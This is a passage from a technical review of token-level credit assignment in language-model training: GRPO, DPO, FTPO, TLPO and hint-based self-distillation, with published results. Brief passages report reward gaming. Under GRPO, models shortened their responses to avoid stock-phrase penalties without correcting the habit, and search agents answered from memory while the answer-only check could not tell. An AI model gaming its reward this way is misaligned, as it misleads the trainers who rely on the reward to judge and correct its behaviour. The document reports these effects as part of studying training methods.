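| Qwen2.5-3B | 33.9% | 36.3% | 42.6% | 41.3% |

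NTHR has a higher average than GRPO across the five tests for every model, but most of its lead comes from a few competition problems. With the largest model, NTHR solves five more AMC problems and one more AIME problem, while GRPO does better on the other tests. These results support the claim about probabilities more strongly than the claim about accuracy.

Dropping the penalties was worse than keeping them. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 39.8 percent when trained only on right answers, compared with 41.1 percent when trained with GRPO.

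### Collapse in search agents

The same displacement can be far more damaging in agents. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, December 2025) studied models that search Wikipedia before answering. Their training followed Search-R1, which rewards only the final answer. All four models trained with GRPO collapsed within 300 steps.

In one run, the probability of right answers first stayed flat while the reward rose. The probability declined slowly from about step 60, while the reward kept rising, and fell sharply after step 120. The gradients then grew out of control. Between steps 120 and 140, a single update lowered the probability of the right answers on more than half of the questions the researchers examined.

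Wrong answers from these agents often begin with a good search. By step 140, about 60 percent of them began with a search that retrieved the same documents as a search from a right answer. GRPO penalized those searches along with the wrong conclusions. The first search became less and less likely, and the model eventually wrote nonsense in its place.

The decline speeds up because the prediction errors e and e′ grow as the model becomes less certain of the shared tokens, so each further penalty on a wrong answer does more damage to the right ones. Search results make this worse because they are unlike the model's own writing, and the model is less certain of what to write after reading them.

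The researchers keep the penalties and add a loss that protects good answers. If an update makes one of a good answer's actions less likely overall, this loss counteracts the drop on the tokens that lost probability. With it, all four models trained without collapsing. The 7-billion-parameter instruction-trained model averaged 48.3 percent on seven question-answering tests, compared with 39.6 percent for the best GRPO version before collapse. Part of this gain may come from training for longer. When the added loss was one-twentieth as strong, training still collapsed, about 20 steps later than with no added loss.

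### When the squeezing effect appears

Displacement spreads from one answer to another through similar embeddings, whereas the squeezing effect that Ren and Sutherland described occurs at a single position. Squeezing is strongest when the distribution is peaked and the penalized token is already improbable.

DPO often meets these conditions because it trains on a fixed collection of response pairs. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that read both images and text, traces the effect to "easy negatives", meaning rejected responses that the model already scores far below the preferred ones. DPO gives such pairs less weight, but often still too much. Suppose the weight has fallen to 0.12 and a rejected token has a probability of 0.001. The push on that token is still about 0.12, while the push from an unlikelihood penalty would be 0.001.

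One remedy, which Deng and colleagues credit to Ren and Sutherland, is to first train the model on both the preferred and the rejected responses with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. This makes the rejected response more probable before it is penalized.

GRPO is less prone to squeezing because it penalizes answers that the model has just written. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* points out that these answers change with every iteration. Once a mistake becomes rare, it is seldom sampled, so training seldom penalizes it again. But a long answer can still contain tokens that were improbable when the model chose them, and penalizing those tokens has the same effect as penalizing "Perth" had on "Sydney".

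Squeezing can also help when the most likely alternative is correct, because the freed probability goes to that alternative. Deng and colleagues suggest this as one reason penalties sometimes raised the probability of right answers in their experiments.

### Learning from wrong answers alone

The best evidence for uniform penalties comes from Zhu and colleagues, who trained models only on their own wrong answers. They had Qwen2.5-Math-7B answer each of 7,500 mathematics problems eight times, and lowered the probability of every token in the wrong answers. The table gives the share of problems solved in one try and the share solved at least once in 256 tries.

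| Training | MATH, 1 try | MATH, 256 tries | AIME 2025, 1 try | AIME 2025, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Right answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| Wrong answers, and right ones at a tenth of the weight | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

Training with penalties alone did almost as well as GRPO when the model had one try per problem. It also preserved the variety of the model's solutions, which rewards for right answers reduced. Rewards concentrate probability on the solutions that the model happened to sample, so the model becomes less likely to find others when it has many tries. The differences on AIME with 256 tries are less reliable than those on MATH, since 6.6 points on AIME correspond to two problems.

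Zhu and colleagues give two reasons why the penalties did so little damage. The update barely changes the probabilities of tokens that the model was almost certain to write, and the penalties for a problem stop once the model stops getting it wrong.

A test with Qwen3-4B suggests that the penalties mainly bring out abilities the model already has. The model can answer with or without a long chain of reasoning first, and Zhu and colleagues trained it in the mode without one. Penalizing wrong answers raised its accuracy on MATH to 94.0 percent, close to the 94.5 percent it reached in the reasoning mode before training. Rewarding only right answers did not improve it. They recommend their weighted method for already strong models. Both models they tested are from the Qwen family.

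These findings can be reconciled with likelihood displacement because the two studies measured different things. Deng and colleagues tracked the probability of particular right answers, word for word, while Zhu and colleagues counted how often the model was right. A model can become less likely to repeat one correct solution but more likely to reach the correct result another way. In the search agents, too, the reward kept rising for about 60 steps while the probability of the sampled right answers fell. A moderate decline in that probability is therefore compatible with progress, though in the search agents it came before a collapse.

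*Harnessing Image Question Dependence for Better VLM Test-time Reinforcement Learning* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains models to answer questions about images without an answer key. It scores each response again twice, once with the image blanked out and once with the question hidden. A token that becomes less likely both times depends on both inputs, and it receives more of the credit when the response has a positive advantage. When the advantage is negative, every token gets the same penalty, so that no part of a poor response escapes it.

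This asymmetry seems reasonable, because a token that doesn't depend on the image may be a blind guess or just the word "the", so a low score is weak grounds for assigning blame. Dividing the credit raised average accuracy on four tasks from 56.4 to 57.1 percent, but the researchers did not try dividing the penalties, so the experiments don't test this reasoning.

### Finding the wrong column

A program that checks answers often has more information than its score conveys. For example, when a model writes a database query, the checker has a correct query to compare it with, and the database returns an error message if the query fails. MRTPO, the method proposed in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, uses such information to find the tokens responsible for the error.

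After the model writes a response, MRTPO runs it through the model again in two contexts. One contains all the information available to the checkers, and the other leaves out the information behind one reward. At each token, MRTPO measures how much the model's predictions differ between the two contexts. In one example, a query read from a table called "telefone", which didn't exist. Removing the error message from the context changed the model's predictions mostly at that word.

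The difference becomes a relevance score, scaled so that the average token in the response has a relevance of 1. Each reward's advantage is then multiplied by

0.5 + 0.5 × relevance

Every token keeps at least half of the uniform share, and the rest depends on relevance. The total for the response stays the same.

This matters most when several rewards conflict. Suppose a query has the right format and runs without an error, but returns the wrong result because it selects the wrong column. The table shows what happens at that column's name, using made-up advantages.

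| Reward | Advantage | Relevance of the column | Uniform credit | MRTPO credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct format | +0.5 | 0.2 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Query runs | +0.6 | 1 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Correct result | −0.9 | 2 | −0.9 | −1.35 |
| Total | | | +0.2 | −0.45 |

With uniform credit, training would make the wrong column more likely. MRTPO would make it less likely by shifting blame toward it, even though a relevance of 2 singles it out only mildly. That value is realistic, since in the experiments the reward for correct results gave selected columns about twice the average relevance.

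The comparison method computed the same separate advantages but spread each one evenly over the response. On six sets of database questions, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B averaged 71.6 percent accuracy with even spreading and 73.2 percent with MRTPO. When the researchers shuffled the MRTPO weights among the tokens of each response, accuracy fell to 71.0 percent. Hu and colleagues had found the same pattern with weights from a reward model's gradients, so concentrating the penalty on the wrong tokens appears to be worse than spreading it evenly.

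MRTPO can also assign blame for an omission, which annotators of translations could not do. If a response should have been in quotation marks, the relevance moves to its first token, where the opening mark belonged. The method needs information that someone can write down and that changes the model's predictions. It cannot, for instance, identify which tokens are to blame when a response breaks a length limit. The extra passes made each training step 10 to 20 percent slower.

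### Separating the search from the answer

For search agents, a simpler check is to have a program test whether the retrieved passages contain the correct answer, which shows whether a wrong answer followed a successful search. *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied this check to a Search-R1 model. Of the search tokens that led up to finding the answer, 38 to 51 percent belonged to responses that then answered incorrectly, and GRPO penalized all of those tokens.

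The researchers also derived how much credit successful searches receive overall. If a share s of n responses found the answer in a search, their advantages add up to

n × s × (1 − s) × Δ / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards and Δ is the difference in accuracy between responses that found the answer and responses that didn't. Take four responses, two of which found it. If both of those are right and one of the others is a lucky guess, the searches earn a total of +1.15. If one response in each pair is right, Δ is zero and searching earns nothing. A model that can often answer from memory therefore has little incentive to search. On Bamboogle, a test with questions that require several facts, accuracy rose with Search-R1 training, but the share of correct answers backed by a retrieved passage fell from 84.0 to 42.9 percent.

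Liu and colleagues' method changes each token's advantage by at most 10 percent, so it never reverses the sign. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −1, the penalty is at least 0.95 for a token in a successful search and at most 1.10 for a token in the final answer.

Within each part of the response, the size of the change depends on the model's confidence. The method adds blame mostly to confident choices, such as a wrong year to which the model gave high probability. It adds credit or softens penalties mostly for uncertain choices, such as an important search term. This only slightly offsets the gradient's weak push against likely tokens, because a 10 percent change to a weak push is small.

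| Training, Qwen2.5-3B | Exact answers | Correct answers backed by a passage |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 37.4% | 76.9% |
| Full method | 43.1% | 93.4% |
| Without confidence | 42.0% | 87.6% |
| Without separating useful searches from later ones | 40.3% | 82.0% |

Most of the gain remained without the confidence scores, so it came mainly from treating searches and answers differently. Such small changes had a surprisingly large effect. Liu and colleagues explain that the extra credit for successful searches always has the same sign, so it accumulates over many responses, while the ordinary rewards and penalties largely cancel.

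Larger corrections were worse. With a maximum change of 15 percent, accuracy fell to 36.9 percent in one test, and with no limit, training collapsed within 145 steps. Even precisely assigned penalties can therefore destabilize training if they outweigh the reward for the outcome.

### Frequent words in preference training

DPO has the same problem with response pairs. It adds up the log-probabilities of all tokens in each response, so the penalty for being the worse response falls on its ordinary words as well as its faults.

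*Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (Saini, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports token counts for a large collection of preference pairs from Anthropic. In a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens, 69 made up 55.1 percent of the text and 85.9 percent of what the two responses in a pair had in common.

To test whether these tokens carry information about quality, the researchers had an existing reward model compare edited responses and measured how often it agreed with the original human judges. Agreement was 67.8 percent with complete responses and 51.7 percent, close to chance, with only the frequent tokens left. With the frequent tokens removed, it was 61.4 percent, compared with 56.7 percent after removing the same number of random tokens.

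Their method drops the terms for frequent tokens from the DPO sum. For one model, it excluded 50 tokens, including "the", "of" and the comma. These tokens stay in the text as context for later ones, and their probabilities can still change through shared parameters. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the score on AlpacaEval rose from 49.7 to 52.8 percent. On Arena-Hard, a similar test with harder prompts, it rose from 52.1 to 53.4 percent.

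A list of frequent tokens is a crude substitute for credit assignment because it includes words like "can" and "or", which occasionally decide whether a sentence is true. The method also changes how much weight each pair gets, because DPO computes that weight from the same sum. The improvement may therefore not come entirely from removing uninformative penalties.

The imbalance is extreme in structured data. In *TAB-PO*, Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained models to extract information from text as JSON records, where a correct and an incorrect record may differ by a single label. They argue that DPO spreads its effect over brackets and field names. As with corrected translations, DPO can do this only after the first difference between the two records.

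Fodeh and colleagues also describe how a correct label can lose probability even as the DPO loss improves. Suppose the correct label's probability falls from 0.20 to 0.10 and the wrong label's from 0.40 to 0.05. The correct label goes from half as likely as the wrong one to twice as likely, which improves the loss, but the model writes the correct label less often. To prevent this, they add ordinary training on correct tokens to which the model assigns low probability. On SciERC, a collection of scientific abstracts, the full method improved the scores for labels and relations by 11.6 percent relative to supervised training alone.

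### What happens to the correct steps

Deng and colleagues tracked the probability of right answers, which came close to testing whether a model still uses penalized words where they are legitimate. Words such as "prime" and "odd" appear in both the wrong and the right answers, so when a right answer becomes less likely, some of these words may have become less likely within it. However, they measured only the effect of a single update on the same question. Neither they nor the other studies tested whether a fully trained model avoids "prime" in other problems.

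Improved accuracy on new problems shows that the models learned more than to avoid the penalized wording. Training on wrong answers alone improved results on competition problems that the model had never seen. MRTPO improved instruction following most on IFBench, which tests kinds of instructions that did not occur in training. The two models gained 2.4 and 3.2 points on it. Neither experiment sorted errors by type, so neither can show whether a particular mistake became rarer in all its forms.

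These averages don't show how much the replacements varied. In the mathematics experiments, the replacements were right more often than the original text. The search agents that collapsed replaced correct searches with nonsense. Agents trained with Search-R1 kept giving correct answers on Bamboogle but increasingly drew them from memory, which checking the final answer can't detect.

Liu and colleagues checked the effect on unpenalized text by testing their 30-billion-parameter model on general tool use, which they had not trained it to do. Its score rose slightly, from 68.6 to 69.1 percent. As a side effect, MRTPO made one model's responses to database questions 40 percent shorter than evenly spread credit did. The researchers attribute this to reasoning that didn't affect the query receiving less credit for a correct result.

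## Training out stock phrases

Trainers who penalize stock phrases want the model to avoid particular words, whereas in the earlier cases such avoidance was an unwanted risk of correcting a fault. A heroine called Elara or a voice "barely above a whisper" is a problem only because language models write such things far too often. Stock phrases are therefore a test of how well training can make chosen words rarer without damaging anything else.

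### Finding overused phrases

In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) found stock phrases by comparing a model's writing with human writing. They had each model write 2,000 texts from Reddit writing prompts, then divided the frequency of each word or phrase in its output by the frequency in human text.

Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, used the name "Elara" 85,513 times as often as people do, used the word "shimmered" 2,882 times as often, and described hearts hammering against ribs about 1,200 times as often. Some of these habits are common to most models. In lists of the 120 most overused words for each of 67 models, "flickered" appeared on 98.5 percent of the lists.

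### The first-token problem

The simplest way to ban a word is to forbid its first token, which also bans every other word that starts with that token. If the tokenizer splits "catatonic" into "cat" and "atonic", for example, banning "catatonic" also bans "cat". Banning thousands of patterns this way removes much of the ordinary vocabulary. With 8,000 patterns banned, GPT-5's rating of Gemma's writing quality fell from 68 to 28 out of 100, and the text became repetitive, misspelled and incoherent.

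Paech and colleagues avoid this with a program that waits until the whole phrase has appeared, then returns to its first token, lowers that token's probability and lets the model choose again. "Cat" remains available unless the model continues with "atonic". The program removed all 8,000 patterns without lowering quality, but backtracking slowed the model by up to 96 percent. The researchers therefore used the program's corrections to train the model itself to avoid the patterns.

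### Lowering one token and raising several

Their training method is Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO). Each training example consists of the text before a banned phrase, the phrase's first token as the rejected option, and several preferred alternatives. In the paper's example, the text is "Once upon a time, Princess", the rejected token is "Elara", and the preferred tokens are "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde". The alternatives are tokens to which the model itself gave a reasonable probability, so nobody has to supply a replacement.

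For each alternative c, the loss is

log(1 + exp(m − Δ_c))

where Δ_c is the logit of the alternative minus the logit of the rejected token, and m is a margin, normally 2. The loss shrinks as the alternative pulls ahead. A weight on each alternative also falls to zero when its lead reaches the margin, at which point the alternative is e² or about 7.4 times as likely as the rejected token. Training then stops pushing them apart.

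Two more terms keep the logits close to their original values. One lightly penalizes changes of more than 0.5 in the logits of the rejected and preferred tokens. The other penalizes any change in the remaining logits much more strongly.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that "Elara" has a probability of 0.80, the four other names have 0.04 each, and the rest of the vocabulary shares the remaining 0.04. With four equal alternatives, the loss lowers Elara's logit four times as fast as it raises each alternative's. The alternatives reach the margin when Elara's logit has fallen by about 4 and each of theirs has risen by about 1.

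| Token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Elara | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| Each of the four alternatives | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| All other tokens together | 0.04 | 0.08 |

The other tokens doubled in probability although their logits stayed the same, because the softmax denominator shrank. This is why the researchers keep these logits fixed instead of penalizing the KL divergence from the original model. A KL penalty would penalize the doubling and push unrelated logits to undo it. Fixing the logits preserves the odds between any two of the other tokens, as do the renormalized targets in Targeted Negative Training.

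Paech and colleagues compared FTPO with DPO on the same examples, giving DPO one alternative at a time. Both responses in each pair share a prefix and differ only in their last token, so the softmax denominators cancel in DPO's loss. DPO therefore also pushes directly on only two logits, raising one and lowering the other. Any wider damage must come through shared parameters, and DPO has no term that holds the other logits in place.

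### How well the aversion took

Each training run stopped once the model favored the alternatives in 85 percent of the examples. The table gives the results for Gemma-3-12B. Suppression is the drop in the frequency of the banned patterns. Lexical diversity combines several measures of vocabulary variety, with the original model set to 100. Language models graded the writing quality and the long stories, which were about 30,000 tokens long.

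| Training and number of banned patterns | Suppression | Lexical diversity | Writing quality | Long stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0% | 100 | 67.8 | 51.3 |
| FTPO, 2,000 | 92% | 101 | 68.9 | 47.5 |
| FTPO, 8,000 | 83% | 95 | 67.5 | 52.3 |
| DPO, 2,000 | 82% | 91 | 63.0 | 36.6 |
| DPO, 8,000 | 81% | 74 | 54.6 | 26.9 |

FTPO had little effect on the model's other abilities. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics stayed within about one point of the original 88.8 percent. The largest loss was on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, where accuracy fell from 59.0 to 55.9 percent with 2,000 banned patterns but did not fall with 8,000.

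DPO can preserve quality better than the table shows, because the table uses a loose value of 0.1 for β, the setting that controls how far the model can move from its original version. With β at 1.0 and 1,000 banned patterns, DPO reduced quality by less than 1 percent but suppressed only 75 percent of the patterns, while FTPO suppressed 94 percent.

FTPO depends on its restraints to preserve writing quality. In one experiment, the researchers trained the model until it favored the alternatives in 95 percent of the examples. Without the light restraint on the rejected and preferred tokens, writing quality fell by 71 percent.

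The method worked about as well on Mistral-Small, with 89 percent suppression of 1,000 patterns, but reached only 66 percent on Llama-3.3-70B. Llama tended to repeat itself after this kind of training, so the researchers trained only its last layer, the matrix W. This restriction probably explains the weaker result. If the hidden embeddings can't change, the model can't learn to distinguish the contexts that lead to a cliché from similar ones that don't.

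### What replaced Elara

The suppression rate counts only the patterns on the list, so it would miss a new cliché. Lexical diversity would fall if the vocabulary collapsed, but one new favorite name per story would hardly affect it. Paech and colleagues anticipated this problem, and their software can analyze the model's writing again after the first ban and add newly overused phrases to the list. But in their published settings for the run with 2,000 patterns, the first round adds all 2,000 and later rounds add none.

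Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, measured what replaced the trained-out phrases. They compared the original Gemma 3 27B with a version trained by FTPO, using about 200 stories from each in English, Spanish, French and German. The chance that two randomly chosen characters had the same name fell from 9.1 to 4.4 percent.

| Model | Most frequent name | Second | Third |
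|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Tiber (68) | Elara (42) | Elias (20) |
| Trained with FTPO | Tiber (47) | Elias (18) | Flora (15) |

Elara dropped out of the top three names and Flora entered. Mozo Quesada and colleagues interpret this as new favorites replacing old ones. Their numbers support only a mild version of that claim, since Flora is far less common than Elara was and names became more varied overall.

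They found much stronger displacement when they banned names in the prompt. When told to avoid its 20 most frequent names, the original model called 44 characters Hemlock and 36 Fitzwilliam. The FTPO version, given a similar list of its own most frequent names, used Fitzwilliam 51 times. Across 20 models, such lists also led to more invented names. In German stories, the share of names that appear in a birth register fell from 43 to 9 percent. These effects came from an instruction, so they don't show that training would displace names as much.

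The study also counted how often stories began with the same four words. FTPO training halved this repetition in English, but the most common Spanish opening appeared as often as before, so the effect on openings apparently didn't carry over to Spanish.

A different use of FTPO provides clearer evidence of displacement. Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization*, a July 2026 article written mainly by Paech, applied it to repetition loops in small reasoning models. The rejected token was the one that started the first repeat. For one model, the share of answers that got stuck in a loop fell from 10.2 to 1.4 percent. But after a first round of training, other tokens could begin to trigger loops elsewhere, and the developers sometimes needed another round to remove them. Training for too long also created new loops.

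### Banned words where they belong

"Wait" and "So" were among the tokens that most often started loops, but reasoning models also use them to check a step or draw a conclusion. Liquid AI reports that suppressing them too much makes reasoning worse, so the developers limited how many training examples penalized the most common tokens. This is direct evidence that penalizing a word at single positions can also make the model less likely to use it where it is useful.

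Paech and colleagues tested legitimate use of banned phrases by asking for a 500-word story that contained a given phrase exactly three times. They report that their methods still allowed banned phrases when the context required them. But this test is easy because the prompt contains the phrase and the model only has to copy it. A harder test would check whether the model still writes "shimmered" when describing a hot road, without the word appearing in the prompt.

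The paper's example of legitimate use, an essay on tapestry weaving, concerns the backtracking program, not a trained model. After "The art of", the model gives "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and the next candidate, "Mural", 0.0005. At a mild setting, the program divides the probability of "Tapestry" by 100, to 0.0099. This is still about 20 times the probability of "Mural", which is too unlikely by comparison to remain a candidate, so the model writes "Tapestry".

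Nobody appears to have asked a model to write this essay after FTPO training. The researchers discard any training example with fewer than four plausible alternatives, which should offer some protection because it excludes most positions where only "tapestry" fits. Even so, a penalty learned from fantasy stories, where a "tapestry of emotions" has many alternatives, could spread to the essay through shared parameters.

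FTPO also has no target frequency. Li and colleagues' penalty on overused words faded as a word approached its human rate, while FTPO stops at a fixed margin between a word and its alternatives. If "Elara" became 90 percent rarer, Gemma would still use it about 8,500 times as often as people do. The same reduction would take a phrase that the model used five times as often as people do down to half the human rate.

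### Goblins

Some verbal habits come from training that didn't target any particular word. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures often in their metaphors. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent and "gremlin" by 52 percent. The increase was even more noticeable with GPT-5.4.

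ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions asked for playful language, accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of all mentions of goblins. Its rate of mentions per response was about 78 times that of all other responses.

The instructions explained only part of this. OpenAI had also trained the personality with reinforcement learning, using a reward for playful, nerdy answers. In 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI examined, answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" tended to score higher under this reward than answers to the same task without those words. The reward was meant to encourage playfulness, and the creature words only correlated with it in the scores, but training made them more likely along with the rest of each high-scoring answer.

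During training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy personality's instructions, although the reward applied only with them. The habit had spread from the prefixes where it was rewarded to other prefixes. A penalty can spread in the same way, making a phrase less likely after prefixes where it was never penalized.

OpenAI describes a second way for the habit to spread. Developers reuse answers from reinforcement learning as examples for later supervised training, so a model learns to mention goblins by imitating its predecessors. A search of GPT-5.5's supervised training data found many mentions of goblins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

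OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward that favored mentions of creatures and filtered training data that contained creature words, but it didn't penalize the word "goblin" itself. GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause and still overused such words, so the company added an instruction against them to Codex, its programming agent.

Removing the reward addresses the cause without teaching the model to avoid anything. Filtering is less precise because it can also remove goblins from fairy tales, much as toxicity filters removed harmless text about minorities. OpenAI has not reported measurements of how later models use "goblin" in fantasy stories. The instruction in Codex is easy to reverse, and OpenAI published a command that removes it.

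### Replies in the wrong language

Multilingual models sometimes slip into another language in the middle of an answer. Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, inserted Ukrainian words into a reply to a Korean prompt. This fault is well suited to a penalty because a program can detect it almost perfectly from the script of the characters. *TLPO* (Choo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) checked 10,937 words flagged by its detector and found only 9 false alarms.

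Their method, Token-Level Policy Optimization (TLPO), has the model write a full response and finds the first token in the wrong language. It then takes the 16 most probable tokens at that position and lets the model continue each one for three more tokens, which shows whether that candidate leads to the wrong language. Each candidate receives the advantage

p × (R − μ) / Z

where p is its probability, R its reward and μ the average reward of the candidates, weighted by probability. Dividing by Z makes the absolute values add up to 1. The table works this out for four candidates with made-up probabilities and one step of size 1 on the logits.

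| Candidate | Before | Advantage | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian word A | 0.50 | −0.45 | 0.33 |
| Ukrainian word B | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| Korean word A | 0.30 | +0.33 | 0.44 |
| Korean word B | 0.15 | +0.17 | 0.18 |

The penalties always add up to −0.5 and the rewards to +0.5, so they cancel, and the step doesn't directly change the logit of any token outside the list. TLPO resembles FTPO in this respect. Choo and colleagues weight the advantages by probability to preserve the relative probabilities of the valid words. At a single position, this works only roughly, since the odds between the two Korean words shift from 2:1 to about 2.4:1.

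The researchers tested the method on four models with up to 8 billion parameters, in Chinese, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. They first allowed English words, since technical terms and abbreviations often appear in English, and then repeated the experiment with English counted as an error too. The table gives averages over all models and languages. A clean response contains no word in a wrong language. ORPO is a preference method similar to DPO.

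| Training | Clean responses, English allowed | Accuracy | Clean responses, English penalized | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 96.7% | 58.4% | 63.3% | 58.2% |
| Imitating good answers | 99.1% | 50.7% | 47.2% | 50.7% |
| DPO | 98.3% | 55.9% | 72.7% | 54.6% |
| ORPO | 97.3% | 55.1% | 69.8% | 54.6% |
| TLPO | 99.2% | 58.1% | 77.6% | 56.2% |

With English allowed, TLPO removed about three quarters of the faulty responses with almost no loss of accuracy. In a test with Llama and Korean, accuracy fell by 4.4 points when TLPO used only four candidates, but by less than one point with 16 or more.

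Under GRPO, three of the four models began to write shorter responses, probably because a shorter response has fewer places for a stock phrase to appear. This let the models avoid stock phrases without correcting the habit of using them, so the researchers left GRPO out of the main comparison.

TLPO also provides unusually direct evidence that penalizing a few tokens can make other tokens with the same fault less likely. In one experiment, Choo and colleagues trained on eight candidate tokens at a time, three of them in the wrong language. Seven wrong-language tokens outside the candidate list also became less likely. In the fully trained models, wrong-language tokens outside the list lost probability overall, while right-language ones gained. At a single position, the softmax alone would have scaled all these tokens by the same factor, so the difference must have come through shared parameters.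 The network apparently represents a language as a feature that many tokens share, and the penalty acted on that feature.

A lesson that broad could also suppress a language when the user wants it. The researchers removed training prompts that contained other scripts, such as translation requests, and left out test questions that called for another language. Their experiments therefore don't show whether a model trained on Korean can still supply a Ukrainian word on request.

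The tests in English come closer to an answer, because the replies should be in English. When training allowed English, the average score for following instructions in English barely changed, from 69.7 to 69.2 percent. When TLPO penalized English words in replies to Chinese, Arabic, Korean and Japanese prompts, the score on the same test fell to 65.8 percent. On a set of difficult reasoning problems in English, the penalty lowered accuracy from 50.1 to 47.0 percent, while training that allowed English raised it to 50.9. The penalty therefore did some harm outside the replies it was meant for. These tests graded the answers but not their language, so the models may have avoided English words or become worse at using them.

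## Giving a local hint instead of a penalty

The methods for stock phrases and wrong languages lower the probability of one token and raise the probabilities of several others that were already likely. A short written hint in the model's context can also make previously unlikely tokens likely, because the model's probabilities depend on its context.

*Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026) describes how Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, used hints to train its coding model. A single rollout of such a model can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, gets a "Tool not found" error and then makes hundreds of valid calls, the invalid call barely affects the final reward, so ordinary reinforcement learning does little to discourage it.

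Cursor's method works on the turn that contains the mistake:

1. The trainers insert a short hint into the context of that turn, such as "Reminder: Available tools…" followed by a list.
2. The model computes its token probabilities for the turn with the hint in place. In this role it is the teacher.
3. Training moves the probabilities of the same model without the hint, the student, toward the teacher's, for that turn only.

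Reinforcement learning on the whole rollout continues alongside. Cursor also used hints to correct coding style and the way the model communicates.

The announcement doesn't report the effect of the hints alone. Composer 2.5 also trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor, so results for the whole model can't isolate that effect. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports one such result, the model's third place on a coding-agent index.

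### Three tool names

Let p be the student's distribution over the next token and q the teacher's. Both models read the tokens that the student originally wrote, and only the teacher's context contains the hint. The loss adds up the KL divergence over the tokens of the turn:

Loss = sum over tokens of KL(p ‖ q)

Training treats q as fixed. Cursor doesn't specify the direction of the divergence, and this version follows the related research. A step of size η changes the logit of token i by

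η p_i × (A_i − average A), where A_i = log(q_i / p_i)

and the average weights each token by p. A_i acts as an advantage, which is positive if the hint makes the token more likely and negative if it makes it less likely.

Suppose a model is about to call a tool to look at a file, and each tool name is one token. Only "read_file" exists, but the model gives "open_file" the highest probability and also gives some to "view_file". With made-up probabilities, the advantages are −2.48 for "open_file", −1.79 for "view_file" and +2.20 for "read_file". The table compares the hint with a negative likelihood penalty on "open_file", using steps of size 1.

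| Update | open_file | view_file | read_file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Teacher, with the hint | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Hint, 1 step | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Hint, 3 steps | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| Penalty, 1 step | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Penalty, 3 steps | 0.07 | 0.83 | 0.10 |

The penalty removes "open_file" faster but replaces it with another tool that doesn't exist, much as penalizing "Sydney" favored "Melbourne". The hint moves most of the probability to the valid name. Under the hint, "view_file" gains slightly in the first step because its advantage is close to the average, but then it declines like "open_file".

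The direction of the divergence matters when the valid name is very unlikely. If "read_file" started at 0.001, the factor p_i would limit its first push to about 0.009. Reversing the divergence to KL(q ‖ p), as one version of Targeted Negative Training does, would make the push q_i − p_i, or about 0.90. Results differ on which direction works better in the studies below.

### Comparisons with one reward per response

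This technique, called on-policy self-distillation, appeared in three papers in January 2026. "On-policy" means the student model is trained on text it has just generated.

In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher error messages, test results or one of the model's own successful attempts. In their example, the model wrote a function that returns the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback was "Don't include n." The teacher's probabilities differed from the student's mainly where the code sets the end of the range. MRTPO, the method for database queries, uses a similar comparison to divide a reward among tokens, whereas here the student is trained to match the teacher's probabilities.

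In *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher a full reference solution to a mathematics problem. The table compares both methods with GRPO. For mathematics, it shows the best average score on three competitions reached during training.

| Task | Model | Before | GRPO | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contests | Qwen3-8B | 27.9% | 41.2% | 48.8% |
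| Tool calls | Qwen3-8B | 57.5% | 67.7% | 68.5% |
| Tool calls | Olmo3-7B-Instruct | 39.3% | 65.0% | 62.1% |
| Mathematics | Qwen3-1.7B | 37.1% | 37.7% | 43.4% |
| Mathematics | Qwen3-8B | 61.8% | 64.0% | 64.8% |

The gain on programming contests is large, but only part of it comes from better credit assignment. When Hübotter and colleagues gave every token the average advantage for its response, the model still outperformed GRPO. The error messages therefore helped even when they weren't used to locate the mistake. Giving each token its own advantage improved performance further.

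The results on tool calls were mixed. The small mathematics model gained much more than the larger one, which scored 63.4 percent after 100 steps, below GRPO's best. However, self-distillation used far less compute, with one response of up to 1,024 tokens per problem, compared with eight of up to 16,000 tokens each for GRPO.

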